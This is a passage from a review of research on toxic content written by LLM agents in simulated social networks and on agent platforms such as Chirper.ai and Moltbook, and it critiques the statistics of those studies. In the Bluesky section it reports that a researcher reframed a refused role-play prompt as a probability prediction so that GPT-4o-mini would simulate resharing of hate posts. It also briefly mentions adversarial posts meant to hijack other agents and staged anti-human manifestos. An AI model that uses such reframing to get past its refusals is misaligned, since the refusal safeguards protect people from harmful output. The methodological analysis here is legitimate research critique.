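- At the start, the agents either followed nobody or all followed each other.
- The feed showed either random posts or mainly popular recent posts from followed accounts.

Each of the eight combinations was run ten times. The prompt for every tweet specified a toxicity "level of conflict, tone, and language style", so the toxicity was instructed in all of the runs. If the agents were milder than real users, the reason was not that the prompts disallowed toxicity.

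Composta and colleagues compared the 95th percentile of toxicity, the score that only the most toxic 5% of replies exceed. They calculated it for replies within each of the four coalitions and between every pair of them. In one combination they show in detail, the real values were all between 0.49 and 0.60, whereas the simulated values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

The agents wrote fewer highly toxic replies than real users, which fits the paper's conclusion that their toxicity varied less. But the agents' toxicity varied more between coalitions. When right-wing agents replied to their own side, the 95th percentile of the toxicity score was 0.46, compared with 0.14 for agents supporting the Five Star Movement. For real users, both figures were 0.51. The model may associate right-wing positions with harsh language, as one would expect if the agents were caricatures like those of Nudo and colleagues.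 Or the classifier may give higher scores to statements of those positions.

The paper also correlates the simulated values with the real ones, and 97% to 98% of these correlations are not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of a poor match than it seems, because the correlations for replies within coalitions use only four points each and have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The real values are also nearly equal, which leaves almost no pattern for the agents to reproduce. The difference between the simulated and real values is stronger evidence of a poor match.

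At the end of each day, active agents updated their opinions on a five-point scale from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. Opinions generally moved towards neutral, whichever model, network or feed the researchers used. They compared this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions change:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(0).

Here xᵢ is person i's opinion, wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j, and sᵢ is i's susceptibility to influence. Each new opinion is an average of other people's current opinions and the person's own original one, which pulls extreme views towards the middle. The agents followed broadly similar paths but moved in jumps. One exception was on civil rights, where in one combination supporters of the centrist Third Pole moved to full approval while the other coalitions stayed where they were.

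Because the benchmark was another model, this result doesn't show that real Italian voters would have become more neutral. It is also weak evidence about toxicity, because the agents' prompts specified the same tone throughout. The 21-day simulation may have been too short for some effects of hostility to appear, since agents almost never unfollowed anyone.

### Hateful posts on Bluesky

Agents can also contribute to hostility by resharing what others have written. Huang simulated this in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*. The study follows three hateful posts that spread on Bluesky in early 2026, aimed at trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and one harmless post about entertainment. The hateful posts used coded language instead of slurs. About 2,200 to 2,900 people reshared each hateful post, and about 3,900 reshared the harmless one.

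Each agent represented one of these people. GPT-4o-mini inferred the person's community, stance on the subject, type of account and past engagement with hateful content from their profile and up to 30 recent posts. The agent then saw the post and which of the accounts it followed had already reshared it.

In a pilot, Huang prompted the model to play the user and decide whether to reshare. The agents reshared the hateful posts 0% to 5% of the time and the harmless one 92% of the time. The model refused to spread hate even when playing a user who would have done so. In the main runs, Huang instead had the model predict the probability that the described user would reshare the post, and the program made a random draw with that probability. This reduced the refusals.

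The prediction prompt is better for modelling people, because real users did spread the hateful posts. A researcher who used only the role-play prompt could easily have concluded that such posts don't spread on Bluesky. The role-play prompt may better show what an aligned model would do if it ran an account itself.

With the new prompt, 98% to 100% of the agents that reshared the hateful posts were hostile to the targeted group, compared with 97.4% to 99.7% of real users. But the agents' stances were inputs, and nearly all the agents were hostile, so almost any selection of them would give a similar figure. Simple rules that ignored the content of the post came within about 0.7 percentage points of the real share, closer than the language-model agents, which were off by 1.0 point.

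Huang's main argument for using language models is that only they distinguished hateful from harmless content with the population held fixed. The prompt supplied some of this ability, because it included the rule that hostile users with a history of toxic engagement reshare inflammatory posts at rates of 0.7 to 0.95. GPT-4o-mini and the newer Qwen3.5-9B agreed closely, but both received the same stances and the same rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that the newer model is calm by default.

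The simulation did not reproduce the size of the hateful cascades. Agents could encounter a post only through an account they followed. Even if every agent had reshared everything it saw, the hateful posts would have reached only 8% to 24% of the people who reshared them on Bluesky, compared with 87% for the harmless post. Most of the others probably found the hateful posts another way, and Huang suggests it was through Bluesky's algorithmic feeds.

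Huang also measured whether people were more likely to share a history of toxic engagement with the user they reshared from than with the users they followed. The simulation matched the direction of the real difference for two of the three hateful posts. The real figure for the third is based on only 19 connections, so that mismatch is uncertain.

A larger problem appeared when Huang collected data on three other posts that were more openly hateful. Only 0.9% to 20.4% of the people who reshared them were hostile to the targeted group. For one anti-trans post, 55% supported trans people, and many of them presumably reshared it to condemn it. Huang didn't simulate these posts. They would be a harder test, because an agent would have to predict whether a person would endorse a post or attack it.

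### Beyond average toxicity

Two forums can have the same average toxicity even if a few prolific users insult everyone in one and most people occasionally lose their temper in the other. Banning ten accounts could help the first forum much more than the second. The Voat simulation probably misrepresents how toxicity is spread across users. The most active 1% of users wrote about 30% of the opening posts in a typical period on Voat, but only about 5% in a typical simulated run. Pairs of users also met again less often in the simulation, which left fewer chances for feuds. On the live platform Chirper.ai, many moderately toxic accounts write most of the toxic content, a pattern that *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes as similar to human networks.

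Apparent agreement can also result from noisy data. The simulated and real forums had similar numbers of opening posts, but the real number varied so much from period to period that the comparison had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. With 30 simulation runs and 30 periods of real data, Tomašević and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Their evidence that toxicity differed is therefore stronger than their evidence that the number of opening posts matched.

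A stricter test is whether agents are toxic in the same situations as the people they imitate. Münker and colleagues tried this with very active users who replied to politicians on X in early 2023. They had Llama 3.2 3B write each user's reply to a post, then used a classifier to compare how offensive and hateful the generated and real replies were. In one version, the prompt contained examples of the user's past replies. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on real replies.

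| Replies | Correlation for offensiveness | Correlation for hatefulness |
|---|---|---|
| English, examples only | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| English, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| German, examples only | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| German, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The best correlation for offensiveness was 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation between real replies (0.57² = 0.32). Fine-tuning helped with English replies, but for English posts in the style of politicians it lowered the correlation for hatefulness from 0.33 to 0.20. The German results were poor, possibly in part because the classifiers were built for English. Münker and colleagues conclude that a simulation validated in one setting needs to be validated again in another, which is a reason for caution about Italian agents too.

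Newer models may better capture broad differences between communities. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compares real and simulated reactions in 207 Reddit communities and finds that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their attitudes much more closely when the prompt described the community. The study measures attitude and tone, not toxicity, and it relies on rank correlations, which can miss errors in how strong the reactions are. If every simulated community were half as hostile as its real counterpart, the ranking would be unchanged and the correlation would still be perfect.

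Matching individual texts isn't enough to make a simulation realistic either. The prompt that Fidone and colleagues chose for COSMOS closely matched Reddit on individual texts, but the full runs appear to have been much more toxic. *ThreadBench* (2026) argues for comparing whole threads, where people bring different points, experiences and tones to the same discussion. A simulation could have the right proportion of rude comments but put them in the wrong threads.

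Adjusting a simulation to improve one measure can make others worse. Pagan and colleagues generated 20 candidate replies for each real one and selected the candidate that a classifier was least able to distinguish from human writing. The selected replies were more human-like in style but less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. Classifiers could still identify artificial text 70% to 80% of the time. Selecting candidates to match real levels of toxicity could also make their meaning less similar to that of the real replies.

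## Observations of platforms where the users are agents

On a live platform, unlike in a simulation, thousands of strangers create the agents, and researchers can only collect what the agents publish. Large studies have examined toxicity on two such platforms: Chirper.ai, which resembles X and opened in 2023, and Moltbook, which resembles Reddit and opened in January 2026. Both provide far more text than any experiment, but researchers cannot rerun either platform with one factor changed.

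### Who runs the agents on Chirper.ai

A person creates an agent on Chirper.ai by writing a description of its character and interests. These descriptions average 192 tokens, and the agent then runs on its own. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy explain that the platform repeatedly gives the model this description and prompts it to choose an action, such as posting, replying, following another agent or searching for posts with a keyword. Each agent also has a memory of its own posts and actions.

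Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, obtained the activity of about 75,000 agents created by more than 30,000 people. They kept the English texts, about 8 million of the 10.4 million posts and comments. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion parameters, generated 48% of the content, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 35%, a Dolphin model about 5%, and GPT-4 only 0.3%. The Dolphin model is from the same uncensored family that Tomašević and colleagues used for their Voat simulation. The two main models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results may not apply to agents running on late-2026 models.

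The platform doesn't document how it chooses which posts an agent sees. Coppolillo and colleagues first assumed that agents read everything posted by the accounts they follow, but exposure estimated this way had no meaningful correlation with what agents liked or commented on. So they counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it commented on that post. By this measure, an agent that reads a hundred toxic posts without commenting has zero exposure. Each comment adds to an agent's exposure and also gives it another chance to be toxic.

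### More toxic replies after toxic posts

Coppolillo and colleagues scored the texts with Detoxify and called a text toxic if its score was in the top 10%. This sets the overall toxicity rate at 10%, so their data can't show how toxic Chirper.ai is in absolute terms. They report the same findings with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

Most toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, although many were replies to harmless ones. Agents on Chirper.ai, unlike those in COSMOS, can partly choose what they reply to. An agent with a foul-mouthed persona can search for a subject that attracts abuse and reply there, but its replies might be just as toxic elsewhere. The subject could also affect the toxicity of the post and the reply separately.

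The next finding is that agents became more likely to have written a toxic comment as they answered more posts, and that beyond about 150 posts the probability reached 1. Coppolillo and colleagues interpret this as an effect of repeated exposure. But they describe the curve as a cumulative distribution, which can only rise. If every comment has the same probability *p* of being toxic, whatever the agent has read before, the probability of at least one toxic comment among *n* is

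1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5%, this probability is 40% after 10 comments, 92% after 50 and over 99.9% after 150. The curve would therefore look much the same even if reading had no effect on the agents.

The probability rose faster with the number of toxic posts answered than with the number of harmless ones, which suggests that comments on toxic posts were more often toxic. The degree of toxicity seemed to matter little, since the effect of posts in the top 5% of toxicity scores did not differ significantly from that of posts in the next 5% (p = 0.117).

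Researchers could test whether exposure to toxic posts changes an agent by comparing its replies to harmless posts before and after it has answered several toxic ones. If its later replies to harmless posts were more toxic, and other agents' replies on the same subjects had not become more toxic, contagion would be a plausible explanation.

### The induced and spontaneous rates

Coppolillo and colleagues also try to separate agents that react to toxicity from agents that start it. They define two measures for each agent:

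- The induced rate is the number of toxic replies to toxic posts, divided by the number of toxic posts the agent answered.
- The spontaneous rate is the number of toxic replies to non-toxic posts, divided by all the agent's toxic replies.

Across agents, the correlation between the two measures was −0.814. Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that some agents are reactive and others spontaneous. They suggest limiting what reactive agents read and checking more strictly what spontaneous agents write.

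Despite its name, the spontaneous rate doesn't measure how often an agent is toxic without provocation. It is a share of the agent's toxic replies, so it depends on the mix of posts that the agent answers. Suppose an agent answers *T* toxic posts and *N* non-toxic ones, and replies toxically with probability *a* to the toxic posts and *b* to the others. Its expected induced rate is *a*, and its spontaneous rate is roughly

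bN / (aT + bN).

The table applies this formula to five invented agents. All of them reply toxically to 10% of non-toxic posts.

| Toxic posts answered | Non-toxic posts answered | Toxic replies to toxic posts | Toxic replies to non-toxic posts | Induced rate | Spontaneous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
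| 50 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The agents in the top two rows all reply toxically 10% of the time, whatever they read. Their spontaneous rates are 0.80 and 0.20 only because they answered different mixes of posts. In the bottom three rows, the mix of posts is the same and only the response to toxic posts changes. The spontaneous rate falls as the induced rate rises, although the agents are equally toxic towards harmless posts. This happens because toxic replies to toxic posts are in the numerator of the induced rate and the denominator of the spontaneous rate, so more of them raise the first and lower the second.

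Agents with few comments make the problem worse. An agent might reply to one toxic post and one harmless post, and write only one toxic reply. If that reply was to the toxic post, its induced rate is 1 and its spontaneous rate is 0, and the reverse if it was to the harmless post. In a population made up only of such agents, the two rates would have a correlation of exactly −1, even if chance alone decided which post got the toxic reply.

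The correlation of −0.814 is therefore poor evidence that there are two types of agent. A better measure would divide the number of toxic replies to non-toxic posts by the number of non-toxic posts answered, which gives *b* directly. If an agent's *a* were much higher than its *b* on the same subjects, that would be evidence that the agent reacts to toxicity.

### Predicting which agents become toxic

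In the same data, Coppolillo and colleagues could predict with about 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic comment, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. But always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time, because that share of the agents had written at least one toxic comment. Four kinds of classifier did almost equally well.

This accuracy could reflect how often agents comment rather than their exposure to toxic posts. An agent that has answered 100 toxic posts has written at least 100 comments, so it has had many chances to be toxic itself. If every comment had a 5% chance of being toxic, an agent with two comments would have about a 10% chance of ever being toxic, and one with 100 comments would have about a 99% chance. A classifier could separate these agents well just by counting their comments.

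An obvious check would be to repeat the prediction using the number of non-toxic posts each agent answered. This might well predict nearly as accurately, because toxic replies correlated almost as strongly with non-toxic posts (0.745) as with toxic ones (0.749). The counts also appear to cover each agent's whole history, so some of the toxic posts may have come after the agent's first toxic comment and so could not have caused it.

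Coppolillo and colleagues have some evidence that instructions don't fully explain the toxicity. They gave agents' descriptions to Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked whether each agent was meant to be toxic. Gemini answered no for about 68% of the agents that had written toxic replies. But the question counted sexual content, conspiracy theories and suicidal thoughts as toxic, and sexual content was the largest category among the flagged descriptions, so some of the remaining 32% may not have been instructed to insult anyone. Conversely, Gemini might not flag a description that invites rudeness, such as "a bitter veteran with no patience for fools".

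The 68% is also a share of agents, not of toxic comments, so agents with toxic descriptions could have written most of the abuse if they posted more than the others. It would also help to know how many of the agents that never wrote toxic replies had toxic descriptions. If almost none did, the descriptions would matter a great deal, even though most toxic agents lacked one.

### How toxic agents connect and what might restrain them

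Hashemi and Macy studied about 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper.ai agents, written between April 2023 and May 2024. They identified toxic posts using Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, and called an agent toxic if it wrote at least one toxic post.

Toxic agents got more likes, views and comments on average, but the difference was small (0.20 standard deviations). For 80% of the toxic agents, their non-toxic posts got slightly more engagement than their toxic ones. For the other 20%, toxic posts got far more, and Hashemi and Macy describe these agents as potential "super-spreaders".

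On human networks, toxic users tend to follow each other. Assortativity measures this tendency. It is 0 if toxic and non-toxic users connect as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they connect only with their own kind. It was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When Hashemi and Macy compared agents that had at least four toxic posts with agents that had none, it rose to 0.10, still below both human figures.

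Other measures in the paper's appendix complicate this result. With the stricter definition, links between toxic and non-toxic agents were 1.66 times as common as expected, while links within each group were less common than expected. That would mean toxic agents connect mainly with non-toxic ones, which contradicts a positive assortativity. The safest conclusion is that toxic agents didn't form a clearly separate cluster. The follower network may also be a poor guide to which agents read each other's abuse, since following had little to do with commenting in Coppolillo and colleagues' data.

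Over time, agents' posts became less like their descriptions and more like the posts of the agents they were connected to. The posts of 4,805 agents with no description also became more like those of their connections. This is consistent with social influence, but a change that affected the whole platform, such as a new model, could also make connected agents more alike. Hashemi and Macy call their work "descriptive rather than causal". The agents without descriptions would be useful for studying toxicity, because any insults they posted couldn't be attributed to a persona.

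Hashemi and Macy also tested a remedy they call Chain of Social Thought. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. For half of the agents, the prompt also told them to consider how the post could affect others' emotions. These agents were 43% less willing to share.

Hashemi and Macy note that this measures stated willingness, not behaviour. On the platform, an agent chooses among many actions, and nobody asks it about a particular post. Agents could also infer the expected answer from the added sentence. That sentence might make them reluctant to share anything, so the experiment needed a second question about harmless posts. If willingness fell only for toxic posts, the case for adding the sentence to every agent's prompt would be much stronger.

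### Moltbook and its human operators

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on their own computer to carry out tasks. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that such an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps posting or commenting. Moltbook shortened the interval from several hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026.

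Outsiders don't know which models most of these agents use. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude, but this group is too small and self-selected to represent the rest. The owners' instructions are also hidden. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent running without supervision can still be following an instruction to be offensive. Researchers also disagree about whether agents have memory between sessions. 10a Labs describes a memory file that provides continuity, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that agents have no persistent memory.

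It is also uncertain whether an agent wrote any given post on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found the site's database unprotected. It showed about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents, and the flaw let people post as any agent. Some of the best-known posts were fakes. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that humans staged one in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language.

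Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent following a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

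After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the timing test, since it suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners.

But the test probably undercounts autonomous agents, because the checklist doesn't require them to post at every check. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each check, its ratio is √(1 − p), so it has to post at more than 75% of its checks to get below 0.5. The change of schedule on 5 February can also raise the ratio. An agent that posted at every check, with ten four-hour gaps followed by 90 half-hour gaps, would have a ratio of about 1.2 and count as human-influenced.

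None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent, which is a good reason not to treat the most notorious hostile posts as spontaneous. The tracing doesn't show how much of the everyday toxicity came from people. Combining Li's timing measure with toxicity labels would at least show whether agents that posted on a regular schedule were less toxic than the others.

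Estimates of how many people were involved also conflict. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Li found four Moltbook accounts that together wrote 32% of all comments, posting within fractions of a second of each other. Having one X account per agent doesn't show that a different person ran each agent, because a single operator could have created many of the X accounts, about 71% of which had a default picture and no biography.

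### How toxic Moltbook was

Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments from the platform's first 40 days and found 27.6% to be toxic, manipulative or malicious. 10a Labs applied nearly the same definitions to 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and got 18.3%.

| Category | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or at most provocative | 72.4% | 81.7% |
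| Toxic (insults, harassment, hate speech) | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative (fear appeals, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric) | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious (scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse) | 7.2% | 1.5% |

Only the "toxic" row is close to what the simulation studies measure, and the two estimates in that row nearly agree. A post that promotes a cryptocurrency scam in friendly language is harmful but not toxic in the usual sense, so the 27.6% figure isn't comparable with the toxicity rate of a simulated forum or of Reddit.

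These figures come from quite different methods. 10a Labs had a language model classify each post and then reviewed about 400 by hand. Reviewers disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that this category may include too much. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled. They converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the labelled posts into 20 clusters per label. They then gave each new text the label of its nearest cluster.

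This method may overstate the rarer categories. The toxic label had as many clusters as the safe one, although far fewer texts were toxic, so more borderline texts could end up near a toxic cluster. Embeddings capture subject as well as tone, so a warning about a scam can have an embedding close to that of the scam itself. This may partly explain why the malicious share is almost five times 10a Labs's figure. The expert-labelled posts also seem to come from the platform's first five days and include no comments, whereas most of the texts the method labelled were comments.

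Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, describe a much calmer platform. They examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that toxic replies were rare, even to posts that told other agents to do something risky. Agents answered such posts with cautions more often than insults. The apparent conflict with the 27.6% figure is mostly a matter of definition, because 3.1% could also be called rare. Manik and Wang identified toxic replies by matching keywords, which catches "idiot" but misses contempt expressed in polite words, so they probably undercounted. Their sample of comments was also small for a platform that went on to produce millions.

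Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, classified the emotions in about 232,000 posts. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 of them, or 0.03%, and two thirds of posts were neutral in sentiment. They suggest that safety training explains the mild tone. The anger figure is about a hundredth of either toxicity estimate, but a post can be demeaning without sounding angry, as when an essay calmly calls humans a failed species. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found pro-human sentiment to be 21 times as common as anti-human sentiment over nine days, so such essays were probably far from typical.

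### Ten prolific accounts and the votes

Harmful content on Moltbook was concentrated in a few accounts. The ten accounts with the largest number of harmful items produced 141,258 of them, 20.5% of the total, but made up 0.03% of the 30,528 authors that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted.

Volume explains about half of this. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the harmful share of each account's output, which implies that the ten accounts wrote roughly 276,000 items, or 11% of the sample. Their items were also nearly twice as likely as average to be harmful (about half, compared with 27.6% overall).

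The largest account posted near-copies of the same text, and only 35% of its output was harmful. Almost everything two others wrote was harmful. For six accounts, 63% to 65% of items were harmful and another 30% to 32% were merely provocative. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't say that these six were related, but such similar figures would make sense if one person had run the same script under several names. In that case, a fifth of the harmful content could reflect the decisions of a few people.

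This concentration also makes an overall toxicity rate unstable. 10a Labs documented two spam campaigns, one of which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A campaign that repeats one harmless slogan lowers that week's toxicity rate even if the other agents behave no differently. Reporting the average rate per account alongside the rate per text would show whether a few accounts were responsible for the overall rate.

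Voting did little to discourage these accounts. The ten together received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. But downvotes were rare across the platform, where only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received one, so the low count for these accounts doesn't mean that agents approved of the abuse.

The ten accounts' large upvote total doesn't show approval either, because it reflects how much they wrote. They received about 0.3 upvotes per item, compared with an average of about 0.9 across the sample. This is evidence against toxic content being unusually popular, but it doesn't prove disapproval, because comments rarely get upvotes and these accounts may have written mostly comments. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that adversarial posts got six times the engagement of normal ones, but those posts were attempts to manipulate or hijack other agents, not insults.

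The platform's checklist may explain the missing votes. Moltbook's documentation had long encouraged agents to upvote good content, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that this worked. Around 1 March, a new version of the checklist explicitly told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Firm limits had much larger effects. For example, new restrictions on recently created agents cut their first-day activity by 88%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a fast-changing site, so other causes may have contributed. Moltbook could test an instruction to downvote insults by giving it to a random half of the agents.

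### Did toxicity spread on Moltbook?

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that toxicity in comments came mainly from the commenters rather than the posts they answered. Their evidence is that only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were under safe posts.

These percentages should be compared with how common safe and toxic items were in the sample. Safe items made up 39.2%, so if comments were unrelated to posts, about 39.2% of safe comments would be under safe posts. The observed share is 1.6 times as high. Toxic items made up only 3.1%, but 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, which is almost ten times as high. The comparison is approximate because toxic posts may attract more comments than others, but it suggests that toxic comments were strongly concentrated under toxic posts, which is nearly the opposite of what Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude.

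Toxic comments were more common under toxic posts, but about 70% of them appeared under posts without a toxic label. As on Chirper.ai, the association doesn't establish contagion, because it could come from the subject or from hostile agents choosing hostile posts. Political discussions had by far the largest share of toxic items, which makes the subject a serious alternative explanation. The labelling method could also exaggerate the association, since a comment and a post on the same subject have similar embeddings.

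Long quarrels were rare on Moltbook. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply of its own, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. A classifier for arguments labelled only 0.01% of the relations between texts as conflicts. Toxicity on Moltbook therefore mostly took the form of isolated comments, not the escalating arguments that people associate with Reddit.

Any influence also seems to have been short-lived. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared the 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the results looked the same for randomly chosen posts that the agent hadn't commented on. Votes had no visible effect on later posts either.

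This test measured meaning and wording, not toxicity, and an agent could become ruder without changing its subjects. It also covered only later posts, so it doesn't rule out an immediate effect on the comment itself. The result is therefore compatible with the short-lived quarrels in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. In contrast, Hashemi and Macy found that connected agents grew more alike, but they followed agents for a year, and Moltbook was only weeks old.

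### Moltbook since its first weeks

In March 2026, Meta agreed to buy the platform, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that its team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The number of agents active each day had already peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues.

The October 2026 version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, roughly three times as much text as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March. It examines activity and popularity, not toxicity. The toxicity figures all come from Moltbook's first six weeks, when spam campaigns were common, the rules changed repeatedly and Meta had not yet bought the site, so they may be a poor guide to how its agents behave now.

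## Contentious topics compared with neutral ones

Most people would expect a thread about abortion to become toxic more often than a thread about food. Simulation researchers often expect the same of agents, but few have measured it. A difference in toxicity between two topics is also easy to misinterpret, because a topic can attract different posters or cause classifier errors without making anyone behave worse.

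### Topic and toxicity among people

Research on human platforms partly supports the expectation that contentious topics lead to more toxicity. Avalle and colleagues compared eight platforms and found that longer conversations were more toxic, although toxicity did not necessarily rise as a conversation went on. They suggest that debate and contrasting sentiments among users make discussions more hostile, an explanation that concerns who is talking to whom as much as the subject. Seckin and colleagues found that controversial Reddit posts tend to draw more toxic replies, but that some highly controversial ones do not.

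*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares polarised and general communities that share a broad subject, using 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities about AI. Twenty-one are "polarised" communities, which exist to support, oppose or debate AI, while the other four, such as r/ChatGPT, discuss it in general. After removing empty and very short posts, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini label the remaining posts, about 336,000, for toxicity using Perspective's definition.

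| Communities | Posts | Toxic | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides (about 40% each) |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Across the polarised communities, 30.0% of posts were toxic, 6.8 times the rate in the general communities. When every community is given equal weight, the rates are still 26.3% for polarised communities and 4.4% for general ones, so one or two large communities don't explain the gap.

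Some of GPT-5.4-mini's toxicity labels are wrong. Three researchers labelled 766 of the posts by hand, and compared with their labels, the model wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless posts from polarised communities but only 2% of those from general ones. Many of the wrongly flagged posts strongly criticised AI products or disagreed without insults. The gap between the communities is still real, since the toxicity rates estimated from the hand labels are about 27% for polarised communities and 2% for general ones.

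The toxicity rate when people discuss AI therefore depends heavily on where they discuss it, even within one platform. The polarised communities may attract hostile people, or their norms may make ordinary members more hostile, but the study can't show how much each contributes.

Toxic behaviour doesn't seem to require a direct clash between opponents either. The mixed communities had the lowest rate of the three polarised types, although the differences between these types are not statistically significant, and they should have had the highest if such clashes were the main cause. Much of the abuse in the one-sided communities was about people who were mostly outside them. However, the study covers only opening posts, and a clash is more likely to show in the replies.

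A surge of interest in the subject had little effect on the toxicity rate. When OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, the number of posts in polarised communities rose by 141%, which increased the amount of abuse, but the monthly toxicity rate in those communities stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

### How a topic could change the toxicity rate

In a population of agents, the toxicity rate for abortion could exceed the rate for food for at least five reasons:

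- The model may have learned the association. Web text probably contains more abuse about immigration than about pasta, so the subject alone could make an insult a likelier continuation.
- The topic may set personas against each other. An agent playing a Republican and one playing a Democrat have more to disagree about on gun control than on hiking.
- The prompt may tell agents to take the topic into account when they decide how rude to be.
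- Hostile agents may choose contentious topics. They would then raise the rate for those topics even if they were equally rude about everything else.
- The classifier may react to words that are common in a subject, such as "Muslim", "kill" or "abortion", and give civil texts a high score.

Author selection can produce a large gap by itself. The toxicity rate for topic *k* is

R(k) = Σ w(a | k) × r(a, k),

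where w(a | k) is agent *a*'s share of the texts about the topic and r(a, k) is the share of those texts that are toxic. Suppose an angry agent is toxic in half its texts, whatever the subject, and a calm agent never is. If the angry agent writes 40% of the texts about immigration and 10% of those about food, the rates are 20% and 5%. Yet neither agent behaves any differently when the subject changes.

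Classifier errors can also create a gap. If a classifier catches a share *s* of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the measured rate is

s × R + f × (1 − R).

Suppose 5% of the texts on each of two topics are toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of the toxic ones. With the false-alarm rates from the Reddit communities, 2% and 9%, the measured toxicity rates would be about 6% and 13%.

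The first three mechanisms change what an agent writes about a given subject, but they have different practical implications. A learned association would probably appear in any simulation that uses the model, whereas an effect of the instructions would disappear with a different prompt. A clash of personas would depend on which agents meet, so discussion of the same topic could be peaceful in a like-minded population and hostile in a divided one.

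### The twenty topics in COSMOS

The COSMOS simulation gives each new post a topic drawn at random from a list of twenty. Fidone and colleagues divide the list equally:

- The neutral topics are food, sports, cinema, music, travel, education, science, fashion, art and fitness.
- The potentially contentious topics are abortion, gun control, immigrants, Islam, gay marriage, gender inequality, vaccination, climate change, government inefficiency and fake news.

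Fidone and colleagues included the second group because polarising topics "are known to elicit more toxic behavior". This is an assumption of their design, not a finding, because they give no toxicity rate for either group.

The overall rate can't fill the gap. In the test of the prompt that they went on to use, 8.12% of texts were toxic. If the two groups had equal numbers of texts, then

(neutral rate + contentious rate) / 2 = 8.12%.

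This equation fits a rate of 8.12% for both groups, which would mean that the topic had no effect. It also fits 4% for neutral topics and 12.24% for contentious ones, a threefold difference, or 0% and 16.24%, which would mean that every toxic text was about a contentious topic. It also fits the reverse, with all the toxicity in threads about food and fitness. The full simulations appear to have had a toxicity rate of about 35%, which allows an even wider range for the contentious rate, from 0% to 70%.

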